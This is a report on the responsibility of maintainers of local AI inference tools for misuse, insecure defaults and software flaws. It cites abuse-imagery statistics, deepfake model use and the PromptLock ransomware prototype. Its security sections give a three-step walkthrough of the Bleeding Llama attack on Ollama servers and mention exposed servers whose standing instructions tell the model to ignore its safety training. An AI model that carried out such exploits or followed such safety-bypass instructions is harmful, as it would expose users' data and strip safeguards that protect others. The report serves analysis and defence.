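# What maintainers of open-source AI inference and serving tools owe for harms caused downstream

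## What do inference and serving tools do, and who maintains them?

Inference is when a trained model computes an output from an input, such as an answer from a question or a picture from a description. Open-source inference and serving tools are programs that do this on hardware the user chooses, such as a laptop, an office server or a rented machine. The best known are llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang and Ollama for text, and ComfyUI for images. They are free to download, and anyone may read and change their code.

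People who use ChatGPT or another hosted service send their prompts to a company's servers, where the company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who runs a model on their own machine has no such company involved. That privacy is a large part of the appeal, but it also means nobody is watching when a user asks for a convincing phishing email. The software's maintainers, the people or bodies that decide what goes into a project and publish its releases, made this private use possible, but they never meet the user and usually don't learn what the user did. Whether they owe anything to the people harmed, and what, is an open question.

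### From the weights file to the answer

When someone types a single Ollama command to chat with a model on a laptop, Ollama downloads the model if it is not already there. The download is mainly a weights file, which contains the billions of numbers, also called parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run is an open-weight model. Open-weight does not mean open source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private and may attach conditions of use to the weights. Weights usually come from a model hub, an online service that stores models and lets users download them. Hugging Face runs the main one. NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, counts more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users on the hub. Ollama also keeps its own catalogue.

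The next step is loading the model, which *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu), a study of security holes in four local tools, breaks into stages. The program reads the file's header, which gives the number of tensors (blocks of weights) inside, then the descriptive metadata, then a directory with the shape and position of each tensor. It uses those figures to calculate how much memory it needs, reserves that memory and moves the weights in. llama.cpp and Ollama can read all this from a format called GGUF, while vLLM uses other formats. Loading finishes before the program processes any text from the user.

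When the user types a question, the tool has to put the conversation into the format used in the model's training, because a language model only continues text. It does this with a chat template, a short script, usually supplied with the weights, that puts special markers around each turn to separate the user's words from the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions. A model with the wrong template usually still answers, but less well, so the mistake is hard to notice. The tokenizer then cuts the formatted text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

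The program runs these numbers through the network and gets back a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the user or the tool sets. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5, so a lower temperature gives more predictable text. The program samples one token, meaning that it draws it at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. It turns the tokens back into words as it goes, and stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. Image models typically start from random noise instead and remove a little of it at each pass.

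In March 2026, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, explained why it is hard to find local models that work well with coding agents. In a remark reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he said that "a long chain of components" lies between typing a task and seeing the result, and that these components are fragile and developed by different parties. He was complaining about quality, but his point also bears on responsibility, because when an output goes wrong, the cause may lie in the weights, the template or the program that ran them, and often no single party built all of these.

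### Runtimes, serving tools, quantizers and front ends

An inference runtime is software that loads a model and computes its outputs. llama.cpp is a runtime written in C and C++ that works on ordinary computers as well as large servers. vLLM and SGLang are runtimes mainly for machines with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

A serving tool makes a running model available to other programs or users, usually over a network interface. Serving one user is simple, but a16z, a venture capital firm that backs vLLM's creators, explains that serving thousands at once becomes very inefficient unless the software carefully manages batching (computing many people's requests together) and caching (storing intermediate results for reuse).

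A quantizer stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Anyone can upload a quantized model to a hub, even if they have no connection to the model's developer or the quantizer's maintainers.

Graphical front ends let people run models through windows and buttons. LM Studio lets the user browse models and chat with them. ComfyUI provides a canvas where the user connects the steps of image generation like boxes in a flow chart.

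Few projects keep to one of these functions. llama.cpp includes a quantizer and a server, vLLM and SGLang both compute and serve, and ComfyUI runs image models as well as drawing the canvas. Sen and colleagues therefore use a coarser division between engines, such as llama.cpp and vLLM, and management layers, such as Ollama. Management layers handle downloads, settings and the network interface, and pass the computing to an engine. Ollama's engine is llama.cpp, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026), so a choice by llama.cpp's maintainers can affect many people who have never heard of the project. Sen and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 61% of popular open-source applications built around language models could run the models locally or on private infrastructure through such platforms or libraries.

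Most of these projects use permissive licences, which let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code, even inside a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. ComfyUI uses the GPL, which also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. Neither kind of licence forbids harmful uses. Both allow forks, which are separately maintained copies of a project that may drop features of the original. Forks are common in this field. For example, a commenter on Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) recommends KoboldCpp to another reader as a fork that combines llama.cpp with an image generator.

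### Who pays the maintainers

The law can treat volunteers, foundations and companies differently even when they publish identical code. EU product rules, for example, depend partly on whether someone supplies software in the course of a commercial activity. Commercial involvement grew considerably in 2026, when three projects that began as academic or spare-time work came under companies or gained companies of their own. The table shows the position at the end of 2026, except for the LM Studio and ComfyUI entries, which describe 2025.

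| Project | Main functions | Licence | Who employs or hosts the maintainers | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | runtime, quantizer, server | MIT (permissive) | Hugging Face; sale to Nvidia pending | none of its own; Hugging Face sells cloud services |
| vLLM | runtime, serving | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | PyTorch Foundation hosts the project; Inferact is the core maintainers' company | venture capital; commercial engine planned |
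| SGLang | runtime, serving | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | RadixArk | venture capital |
| Ollama | management layer, serving | MIT (permissive) | Ollama Inc. | cloud subscriptions; venture capital |
| LM Studio | graphical front end, serving | closed source, free to use | Element Labs | services for businesses |
| ComfyUI | image runtime, graphical front end | GPL 3.0 | Comfy Org | hosted version and paid add-ons |

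llama.cpp has travelled furthest. Gerganov released it in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA model, which until then had needed Nvidia hardware, could run on a MacBook. The first README admitted that the code "was hacked in an evening", as Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls. In February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face, which undertook to fund the project and promised them "full autonomy" over its technical direction. By November, when they released version 1.0.0, so many applications depended on the code that the team committed itself to flagging every update that would break them. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) also lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel as providers of hardware support.

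Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the team's new employer, for $12.93 billion. That is a very high price for a company whose annual revenue Fortune (2026) puts at roughly $150 million. Most of the revenue comes from cloud services, including private versions of the hub and managed hosting for models, according to Deutscher's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). An analyst quoted there thinks Nvidia is paying for early knowledge of which models and datasets developers are choosing, rather than for that revenue. Nvidia has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that as of 4 December the sale still needed regulatory clearance and the companies aimed to close it in the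 first half of 2027. If it goes through, Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, will own the main hub and employ the core team of the most widely used local runtime. Nvidia also describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to that hub.

vLLM came out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. In January 2026 its creators and core maintainers founded Inferact, with $150 million from investors who valued the company at $800 million, according to Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised them. Inferact intends to build a commercial inference engine, as Analytics India Magazine's *Andreessen-Backed Inferact Raises $150 Mn to Develop Next-Gen Commercial Inference Engine* reports. The open-source project sits with the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. Outsiders easily run the two together: the jobs site Simplify describes Inferact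 as the owner of vLLM and, in the same short list, credits the project with "vendor-neutral governance under PyTorch". It matters which description a court or regulator adopts, since one makes vLLM a company's product and the other a shared project to which a company's staff contribute. SGLang has taken a similar commercial turn. Its new company, RadixArk, raised money at a valuation of $400 million, according to unnamed sources of Temkin (2026), in *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM*.

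The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* reports that the company had 14 staff when it raised $65 million in July 2026, and that it claims 8.9 million developers a month, double the number in January. Ollama's local program is free, but the company also sells subscriptions of up to $100 a month to a cloud service that runs models too big for the customer's own machine. Some users have complained that the paid service draws attention away from the free one, which the company denies. More importantly for the question of responsibility, the same command can run a small model on the user's laptop or a very large one on remote hardware, and in the second case the prompt goes to a service that Ollama operates. The company is then in much the same position as any other hosted service, with at least the technical means to refuse a request or close an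 account.

Volunteers still send code to all the open projects, and they run many of the forks and smaller front ends. But the typical maintainer of the projects most people use is no longer an unpaid hobbyist.

### The other parties in the chain

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the software behind an AI system into layers for data, training and inference, with shared infrastructure beneath them. Quantizing and serving belong to the inference layer, the last before the user. Maintainers in this layer also build on other people's work. Together, the 48 open-source projects the paper measures depend on 11,508 software packages.

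When a housing charity offers tenants an advice chatbot, it relies on several other parties. A model developer, perhaps Meta or a Chinese laboratory, trained the model and released the weights. A publisher of quantized models made a smaller version, and a hub stored it. The maintainers of vLLM wrote the software that runs it. A compute host, such as a cloud company, rents out the GPUs. The charity is the deployer, the EU's term for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, and the tenants are its users. Fewer parties are involved when a hobbyist runs a model at home. One person owns the computer, picks the model and types the prompts, so no cloud company or other organisation is between the software and what that person does with it. EU law does not count personal, non-professional use as deployment.

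The maintainers' best argument that they are neutral conduits, who pass on what others supply without choosing or shaping it, is that they can know very little about the models their tools run. llama.cpp supports more than 150 variants of model design, and its maintainers do not pick which model a user loads. They also could not judge a model by reading its file. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, an expert can work out how ordinary software behaves from its code, but nobody can infer how trained weights behave by inspection alone.

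The opposite view treats the tools as a control point, a place in the supply chain where one actor's decision can prevent or limit harm by many users. Fourteen people at Ollama decide what millions of developers install. The US Justice Department is considering the hub in similar terms, but as a question of competition. It is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. However, a company can dominate the distribution of software without being able to influence what people do with their copies.

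The maintainers' role also depends on the kind of harm. A fraudster may misuse a runtime that works exactly as its maintainers intended. A flaw in the same runtime may let an attacker take over the computer of someone who did nothing wrong. A quantizer may weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without anyone intending it. The maintainers could look like suppliers of a general tool in the first case and still hold a control point in the other two.

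## Which harms do people cause with locally run models?

An inference or serving tool can contribute to harm when a user misuses it, when it has a fault or an unsafe default setting, or when it makes a model worse, as a quantizer may. A maintainer can fix a security hole or test a quantizer without knowing anything about the users, but preventing misuse means interfering with what people do on their own machines.

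Some cases involve both an unsafe setting and misuse, such as when someone leaves an Ollama server open to the internet and a stranger uses it to write scam emails. Users can also change models through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Fine-tuning a model to produce abuse images is misuse because the user decided on the change.

### Sexual images of children

The best-documented misuse is the making of sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity that assesses suspected child sexual abuse material and works with internet companies to remove it. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse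 Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 figure of 4,586, which is about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images of all kinds that year.

The number of AI-generated abuse videos has grown much faster. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It places 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos that analysts saw. The 2026 figures cover only still images, so they don't show whether the number of videos kept rising.

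Offenders who use AI to make child sexual abuse material seem to prefer running the models themselves. In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* reported that many of the deepfake videos its analysts saw appeared to have been made with free, open-source software. By 2026 the foundation was calling open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice", because they work offline and nobody moderates the prompts. Members of dark web forums warn each other against hosted generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that this anonymity, together with the ease of customising a model, makes it easier to seek out, produce or share such material. They infer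 this effect from theories of how people come to offend and do not measure it.

Much of the customising relies on low-rank adaptations, or LoRAs, which are small files that adjust a model's output without changing its original weights. People can make and run them on an ordinary home computer. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts examined one forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. UK law now forbids making or distributing such models, but people can still pass the files on privately.

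None of the totals shows how many images came from locally run software, let alone from a particular program such as ComfyUI. Metadata in an image file can identify the software, but it is often missing. Analysts see what people post or share, but much of the material stays on private devices or moves through encrypted networks. The evidence that offenders prefer local tools also comes largely from forums whose members take unusual care not to be traced, and other offenders may not share that preference.

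Figures from victims are no more specific about the tools. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Those reports may include images altered with ordinary editing software as well as with AI.

### Deepfake videos and where the models come from

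In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which open-weight video models people use for explicit content. They selected ten model families that each had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums (three general and three explicit), on Civitai, a site where people share custom image and video models, and in an archive of Civitai models. If a family's share of the explicit results is larger than its share of the other results, people use it disproportionately for explicit content.

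The table gives the shares, in percent, for the four families that the study singles out.

| Model family | Reddit, non-explicit | Reddit, explicit | Models on Civitai and archive, non-explicit | Models on Civitai and archive, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 62.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 | 6.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

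Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together account for about 86% of the explicit results on Reddit. The evidence against the other two models, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, is weaker. Each has a larger share of explicit content than of non-explicit content on only one of the study's three measures, which include a count of videos on Civitai. Wan accounts for more than 90% of both the explicit and the non-explicit videos on Civitai, which suggests that its prominence partly reflects its overall popularity.

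Kamachee and colleagues did not search for non-consensual images directly, for legal and ethical reasons. They assume that people favour the same models for deepfakes of real people as for explicit videos in general. Search results also don't show which program ran the model, or how many videos people made but never posted.

The study describes a supply chain that begins with developers such as Alibaba, who release the model weights. Hubs distribute the weights, and other people download them, produce explicit variants and upload those. Some variants end up in "nudify" apps, which let people with no technical skill turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Others go to individuals who run them at home. The study identifies the developers and the hubs as the bottlenecks, because there are few of them and every model passes through them. It does not list runtimes as a separate stage.

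Even so, software other than the models plays a large part in Kamachee and colleagues' history of image deepfakes. When Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, people at first misused it mostly to make pictures of celebrities. Within months, other developers had published a method for teaching a model one person's face from a few photographs, along with easier interfaces and ready-made workflows, and private individuals became targets too. Kamachee and colleagues regard such software as the last breakthrough needed for widespread misuse. This is evidence that the tools matter as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular one does.

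One toolmaker, Comfy Org, is named in a footnote to the study. The company, which is behind ComfyUI, repackaged Wan 2.2 for its program and published the copy on Hugging Face, and the study counts that copy among the versions of Wan 2.x. Nothing in the study links the copy to abuse. But a company that publishes a model in a convenient form has chosen which model to supply, so it can't fully rely on the argument that maintainers have no control over what their users load.

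### Malware that calls a local model

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock sent requests through Ollama's interface to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply. No AI company would see those requests.

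PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. They uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, without clearly marking where it came from. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. ESET (2025) updated its announcement on 3 September to say that the samples closely resembled the university's prototype, which supported its view that they were a proof of concept. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) therefore classes the case as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than as an incident.

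PromptLock therefore shows that such an attack is feasible, but it should not be included in any count of victims. Criminals can also use hosted models. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described one who had used its hosted model, Claude, to develop ransomware, even though the company can monitor and ban its customers.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

What people can do with a local tool depends on the models available for it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer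 gap for cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

The lag gives people time to prepare. If a new hosted model is good at breaking into computers, its developer can watch for abuse, block accounts and tighten the safeguards while software companies fix the weaknesses the model can find. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone with suitable hardware can use it unobserved, and neither its developer nor the maintainers of the runtime can recall the copies. A lag of three months rather than six halves the time for repairs, and hosted services' safeguards delay a determined criminal for less time.

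These figures describe the best open-weight models, which are often much too large for a laptop. The lag is probably longer for someone working entirely at home, since renting hardware involves a cloud company again. For sexual images the lag matters much less, because old models are good enough. Civitai lists more than 37,000 explicit variants of the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022.

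### Would restricting one tool have prevented the harm?

Without some runtime, a weights file does nothing. In that sense every harm in this area depends on inference software, but it doesn't follow that restricting any one program would have prevented much of it. Suppose that a share *s* of some harm involves a particular tool, and that after the maintainers restrict it, a fraction *r* of that harm continues by other means. The restriction prevents

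*s* × (1 − *r*)

of the total. If one program were behind half of all abusive videos, and the people making them would have produced nine out of ten with something else, restricting it would prevent 5%. The numbers are invented for illustration. Neither the foundation's counts nor the search results on Reddit and Civitai measure *s* or *r* for any runtime.

*r* is probably high among skilled and determined users. Their installed copies keep working, and the licences allow anyone to publish a fork without the restriction. A malware writer who could no longer use Ollama could directly call llama.cpp, the engine underneath it. Users have also quickly worked around restrictions on other parts of the chain. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some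 stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to reporting cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2 but appears to have included them again for its successor, SDXL. Civitai has 186 explicit variants of version 2 and 19,015 of SDXL. The researchers take this as evidence that filtering works, though they allow that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may also have contributed. But people who wanted explicit images could stay with version 1 and later move to SDXL, so the comparison shows that a restricted model attracts less misuse without showing whether total misuse fell.

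People can also use hosted services in place of local models. In late December 2025, Grok users began creating non-consensual sexual images on a large scale, peaking at 7,751 sexualised images an hour by one researcher's estimate. The wider public evidently did not share dark web forum users' distrust of Grok.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles reduce harm even when people can get around them. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although anyone who searched harder could still find it. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small inconvenience may stop them. In South Korea, where thousands of deepfakes circulated on Telegram in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

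This is a strong argument for acting against nudify apps and the hubs that supply them with models. It is weaker for runtimes, because a teenager who uses an app never installs a runtime. The app's operator runs the software on a server, has a financial reason to keep it working, and can remove a restriction for every customer at once. An obstacle in ComfyUI might stop only people who are willing to install it but can't or won't look for an unrestricted version, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

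If the main projects all adopted the same restriction, *r* would fall, because users would have fewer well-maintained alternatives. Each maintainer can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little, even if acting together would achieve more. The existence of substitutes also doesn't settle whether a maintainer is to blame. A locksmith who knowingly sells tools to a burglar has done wrong even if the shop next door would have sold them.

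## Who answers for insecure defaults and software defects?

Maintainers can't excuse security holes by arguing that a determined user would just switch to another tool, though they can use that argument against policing their users. People want the software they run to be safe, and hardly any of them could find a mistake in the code that reads a model file. Responsibility is harder to assign when the code works as intended but a setting leaves the computer open to strangers, because the maintainers decided what the setting allows and the user decided to change it.

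### Ollama servers open to the internet

In January 2026, the security groups SentinelLABS and Censys published a count of Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. A stranger can send prompts to such a server while its owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS thinks this would suit someone who wants to mass-produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation, but it doesn't report any cases.

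Most of the servers were open only some of the time, so the number open on any given day was well below 175,108. Of the total, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. The security company Oligo found about 10,000 open servers in 2024, and another, Cyera, put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026. The methods probably differ too much to give a rate of growth, but many servers were clearly still open in 2026.

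About 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, meaning the model can generate requests for another program to do something, such as run code or read a file. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious risk it found. However, Ollama advertises tool calling whenever a model can write such requests, and a separate program has to carry them out, so the figure doesn't show how many servers had access to anything sensitive. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. The scans could detect only instructions that the servers revealed.

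SentinelLABS also had trouble identifying the servers' owners. Depending on the method, it could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of the servers, and many others were on home connections, where no hosting company can switch a machine off. Warning owners afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for a safe default.

### Whose choice is the exposure?

By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Users can open it to other machines by changing the OLLAMA_HOST setting, as described in Ollama's FAQ. The value 0.0.0.0 makes it listen on every network the computer is connected to, including the internet if the computer has a public address. On this account, the user causes the exposure by changing the default.

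Cyera contradicts this and states that Ollama listens on all networks by default. The likely explanation is Docker, which packages a program in a "container" with everything it needs to run. The security company Wiz notes that Ollama's server does listen on 0.0.0.0 by default in Docker. Ollama's installation command for Docker also connects the container's port to the same port on the host computer, and Docker opens that port on every network unless the user specifies an address. Someone who copies the command onto a rented server could therefore expose Ollama to the internet without changing any settings. Adding 127.0.0.1 to the command would prevent this. SentinelLABS does not separate Docker installations from the rest, so its count can't show how much of the exposure comes from users' decisions and how much from Ollama's.

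Even users who open the server on purpose may have little choice. Someone who wants to reach the model on their desktop computer from their phone has to open it to the network, and Ollama has no password to protect it. The FAQ also explains how to connect Ollama to ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, two services that can give a program on a home computer a public web address, but it doesn't advise users to add a password there either.

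Ollama has consistently left access control to the people who run its software. Its documentation states that the local interface requires no authentication, meaning any check on who is making a request, though direct access to the company's cloud service requires a key. Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* recounts that in 2024 the maintainers accepted four of six reported vulnerabilities and disputed the other two, which were that anyone who could reach a server could make it download a model from an untrusted source or send its models elsewhere. The maintainers replied that they recommend people "filter which endpoints are exposed to end-users", using a proxy or similar software. An older version of the project's security policy, Ollama's *Security*, also encourages users to secure access to hosted copies. However, an advisory in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response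 centre, treats the missing authentication as a vulnerability in its own right.

Ollama has good reasons not to require a password from everyone. Most people run it on a laptop that nobody else can reach, and a login would get in the way of other programs that use it. Large organisations often have their own login systems and would rather use those. But Ollama could require a key only when someone makes the server reachable from other computers, which would leave laptop users unaffected. Oligo suggested another compromise, which was to move the functions for managing models to a separate port, as two other serving tools, TorchServe and Triton, already do. An owner could then let other people chat with a model without letting them upload, copy or replace it.

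### The Bleeding Llama memory leak

In February 2026 Cyera reported a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory. Its official number is CVE-2026-7482, CVE being the public catalogue of security flaws, but Cyera calls it Bleeding Llama. The flaw was in the quantizer, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes an attack that takes three requests and no password:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file whose header claims that a tensor contains, for example, a million numbers, when the file holds only a fraction of them.
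2. The attacker asks Ollama to convert the file to a different precision. The quantizer trusts the header and reads past the end of the file's data, into whatever else is in the server's memory. Conversion usually loses detail, which would garble the stolen data, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers loses nothing.
3. Ollama saves the result as a new model. The attacker has given this model a name that contains the address of their own server, and tells Ollama to upload it there.

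The stolen memory can include other users' conversations, the standing instructions given to models, and passwords or keys for other services. Cyera demonstrated the attack but reports no real victims. Ollama is mostly written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading beyond the end of its data, but the programmers had switched off that protection in this part of the code.

The last step relies on the upload function that Oligo complained about in 2024. If Ollama had then moved its management functions to a separate port, an outsider who could reach only the chat functions could not have carried out this attack. The maintainers would still have had to fix the quantizer, but far fewer people would have been at risk until they did.

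On 25 February, 23 days after receiving the report, Ollama acknowledged it and sent a proposed fix. Version 0.17.1, released that day, included the fix, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The release notes list six changes, such as better memory use and support for another model design, but don't mention a security fix (GitHub, 2026). On 26 February, Cyera's researcher warned Ollama that people would not know the update was urgent. Ollama had left it to the researcher to obtain a CVE number, and MITRE, the American organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, had not resolved the request by late April. Another body, Echo, then assigned a number, and the entry became public on 1 May, about nine weeks after the fix.

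MITRE was responsible for much of that delay, but Ollama could have added a line to its release notes at any time. Keeping quiet about a fix at first to avoid showing attackers where to look, as some developers do, makes less sense for open-source software, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Ollama's Mac and Windows programs download updates automatically, but Linux users have to run the installer again, and they are less likely to do so if they think the update only adds support for another model. NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, now names 0.17.1 as the first safe version. It also confirms that ordinary installations accept connections only from the local machine, but adds that many people change this.

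### The same mistakes in several tools

Bleeding Llama is one of many vulnerabilities found in local tools. Sen and colleagues collected 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, another management layer, and rated 41 of them as high or critical in severity. The table groups them by cause.

| Cause | llama.cpp | vLLM | Ollama | LocalAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
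| Trusting the figures in a model file | 11 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Running untrusted code | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| No limit on the time or memory a request can use | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Weak or missing access control | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Flaws in caches that several users share | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All causes | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

The totals can't be used to rank the tools by safety, since researchers find more vulnerabilities in software they examine more closely. They do show that careful users can still be harmed. In 25 of the 60 cases, the attacker needs only a malicious model file, and the damage happens before anyone types a prompt. Model hubs scan for some kinds of dangerous files, but a file can pass those scans and still exploit a bug in the program that loads it.

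Many of the repairs were easy. Sen and colleagues found that memory errors could often be fixed with a single check that a number in the file was not too large. But a fix in one project doesn't necessarily reach others. llama.cpp's maintainers had already fixed a flaw involving files that declare an impossible number of metadata entries. LocalAI used a different program to read the same format, and the researchers crashed it with a file that declared more than 4 billion entries.

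They also built a testing tool, which found seven new vulnerabilities and 13 old ones that could still be exploited. Nine of the 13 were in vLLM 0.8.3, a version from the spring of 2025, so they are weak evidence that vLLM's maintainers are slow to fix reported vulnerabilities.

How much anyone can expect of maintainers also depends on their resources. In its security policy (*SECURITY.md*), the llama.cpp project describes its maintainers as volunteers who make a reasonable effort, and it asks for at least 90 days to fix a problem before anyone makes it public. The description fits less well now that Hugging Face employs the core team.

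### Safer defaults that people kept

Hugging Face's software shows that maintainers can remove a whole type of attack. For years, people commonly shared models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. The computer runs these instructions when it opens the file, so anyone who downloaded a pickle model was trusting its author not to include malicious code.

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file can hold only numbers and a plain-text description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code from its author. The company later made it the default format for saving models in Transformers, its widely used library for running and training them. Users benefited without having to learn anything about security, and they gave up very little.

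Sen and colleagues' findings show why replacing a dangerous file format works better than trying to load it safely. vLLM had two vulnerabilities from loading model weights with pickle. It loaded them through PyTorch, which has a restricted mode that is supposed to load only the weights, but a flaw in versions before 2.6.0 let attackers bypass it. vLLM also used pickle to pass data between machines in a cluster, which led to seven more vulnerabilities, and Sen and colleagues recommend replacing it there too.

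Some models can't run without additional code from their authors. Transformers doesn't run such code by default. The user has to turn on an option whose name, `trust_remote_code`, makes the risk clear. This is a weaker protection than safetensors, because people who badly want to try a model may turn the option on without reading the code. But they at least have to make a decision, unlike someone who copies Ollama's Docker command.

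Anyone could publish a fork of Transformers without these protections, just as they could remove a filter meant to prevent misuse. But few people would want such a fork, because the protections defend their own computers, whereas a filter blocks users who want to make forbidden images. Maintainers therefore have much more influence over security than over what people do with a model.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

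The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold or given away in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. The Act covers product security, so it does not require a runtime to refuse harmful prompts. It treats open-source projects differently depending on who is behind them.

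| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A person or company that develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge | Assess the risks, provide secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities and report attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software steward | An organisation that is not the manufacturer but gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use | Adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and do some reporting | None |
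| Non-commercial developer | Someone who publishes open-source software without making money from it, and is not a steward | None | None |

Under the Act's preamble, a company can engage in commercial activity without charging for its software, for example by offering a software platform through which it makes money from other services. But a project does not become commercial merely because companies give it money or contribute code. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

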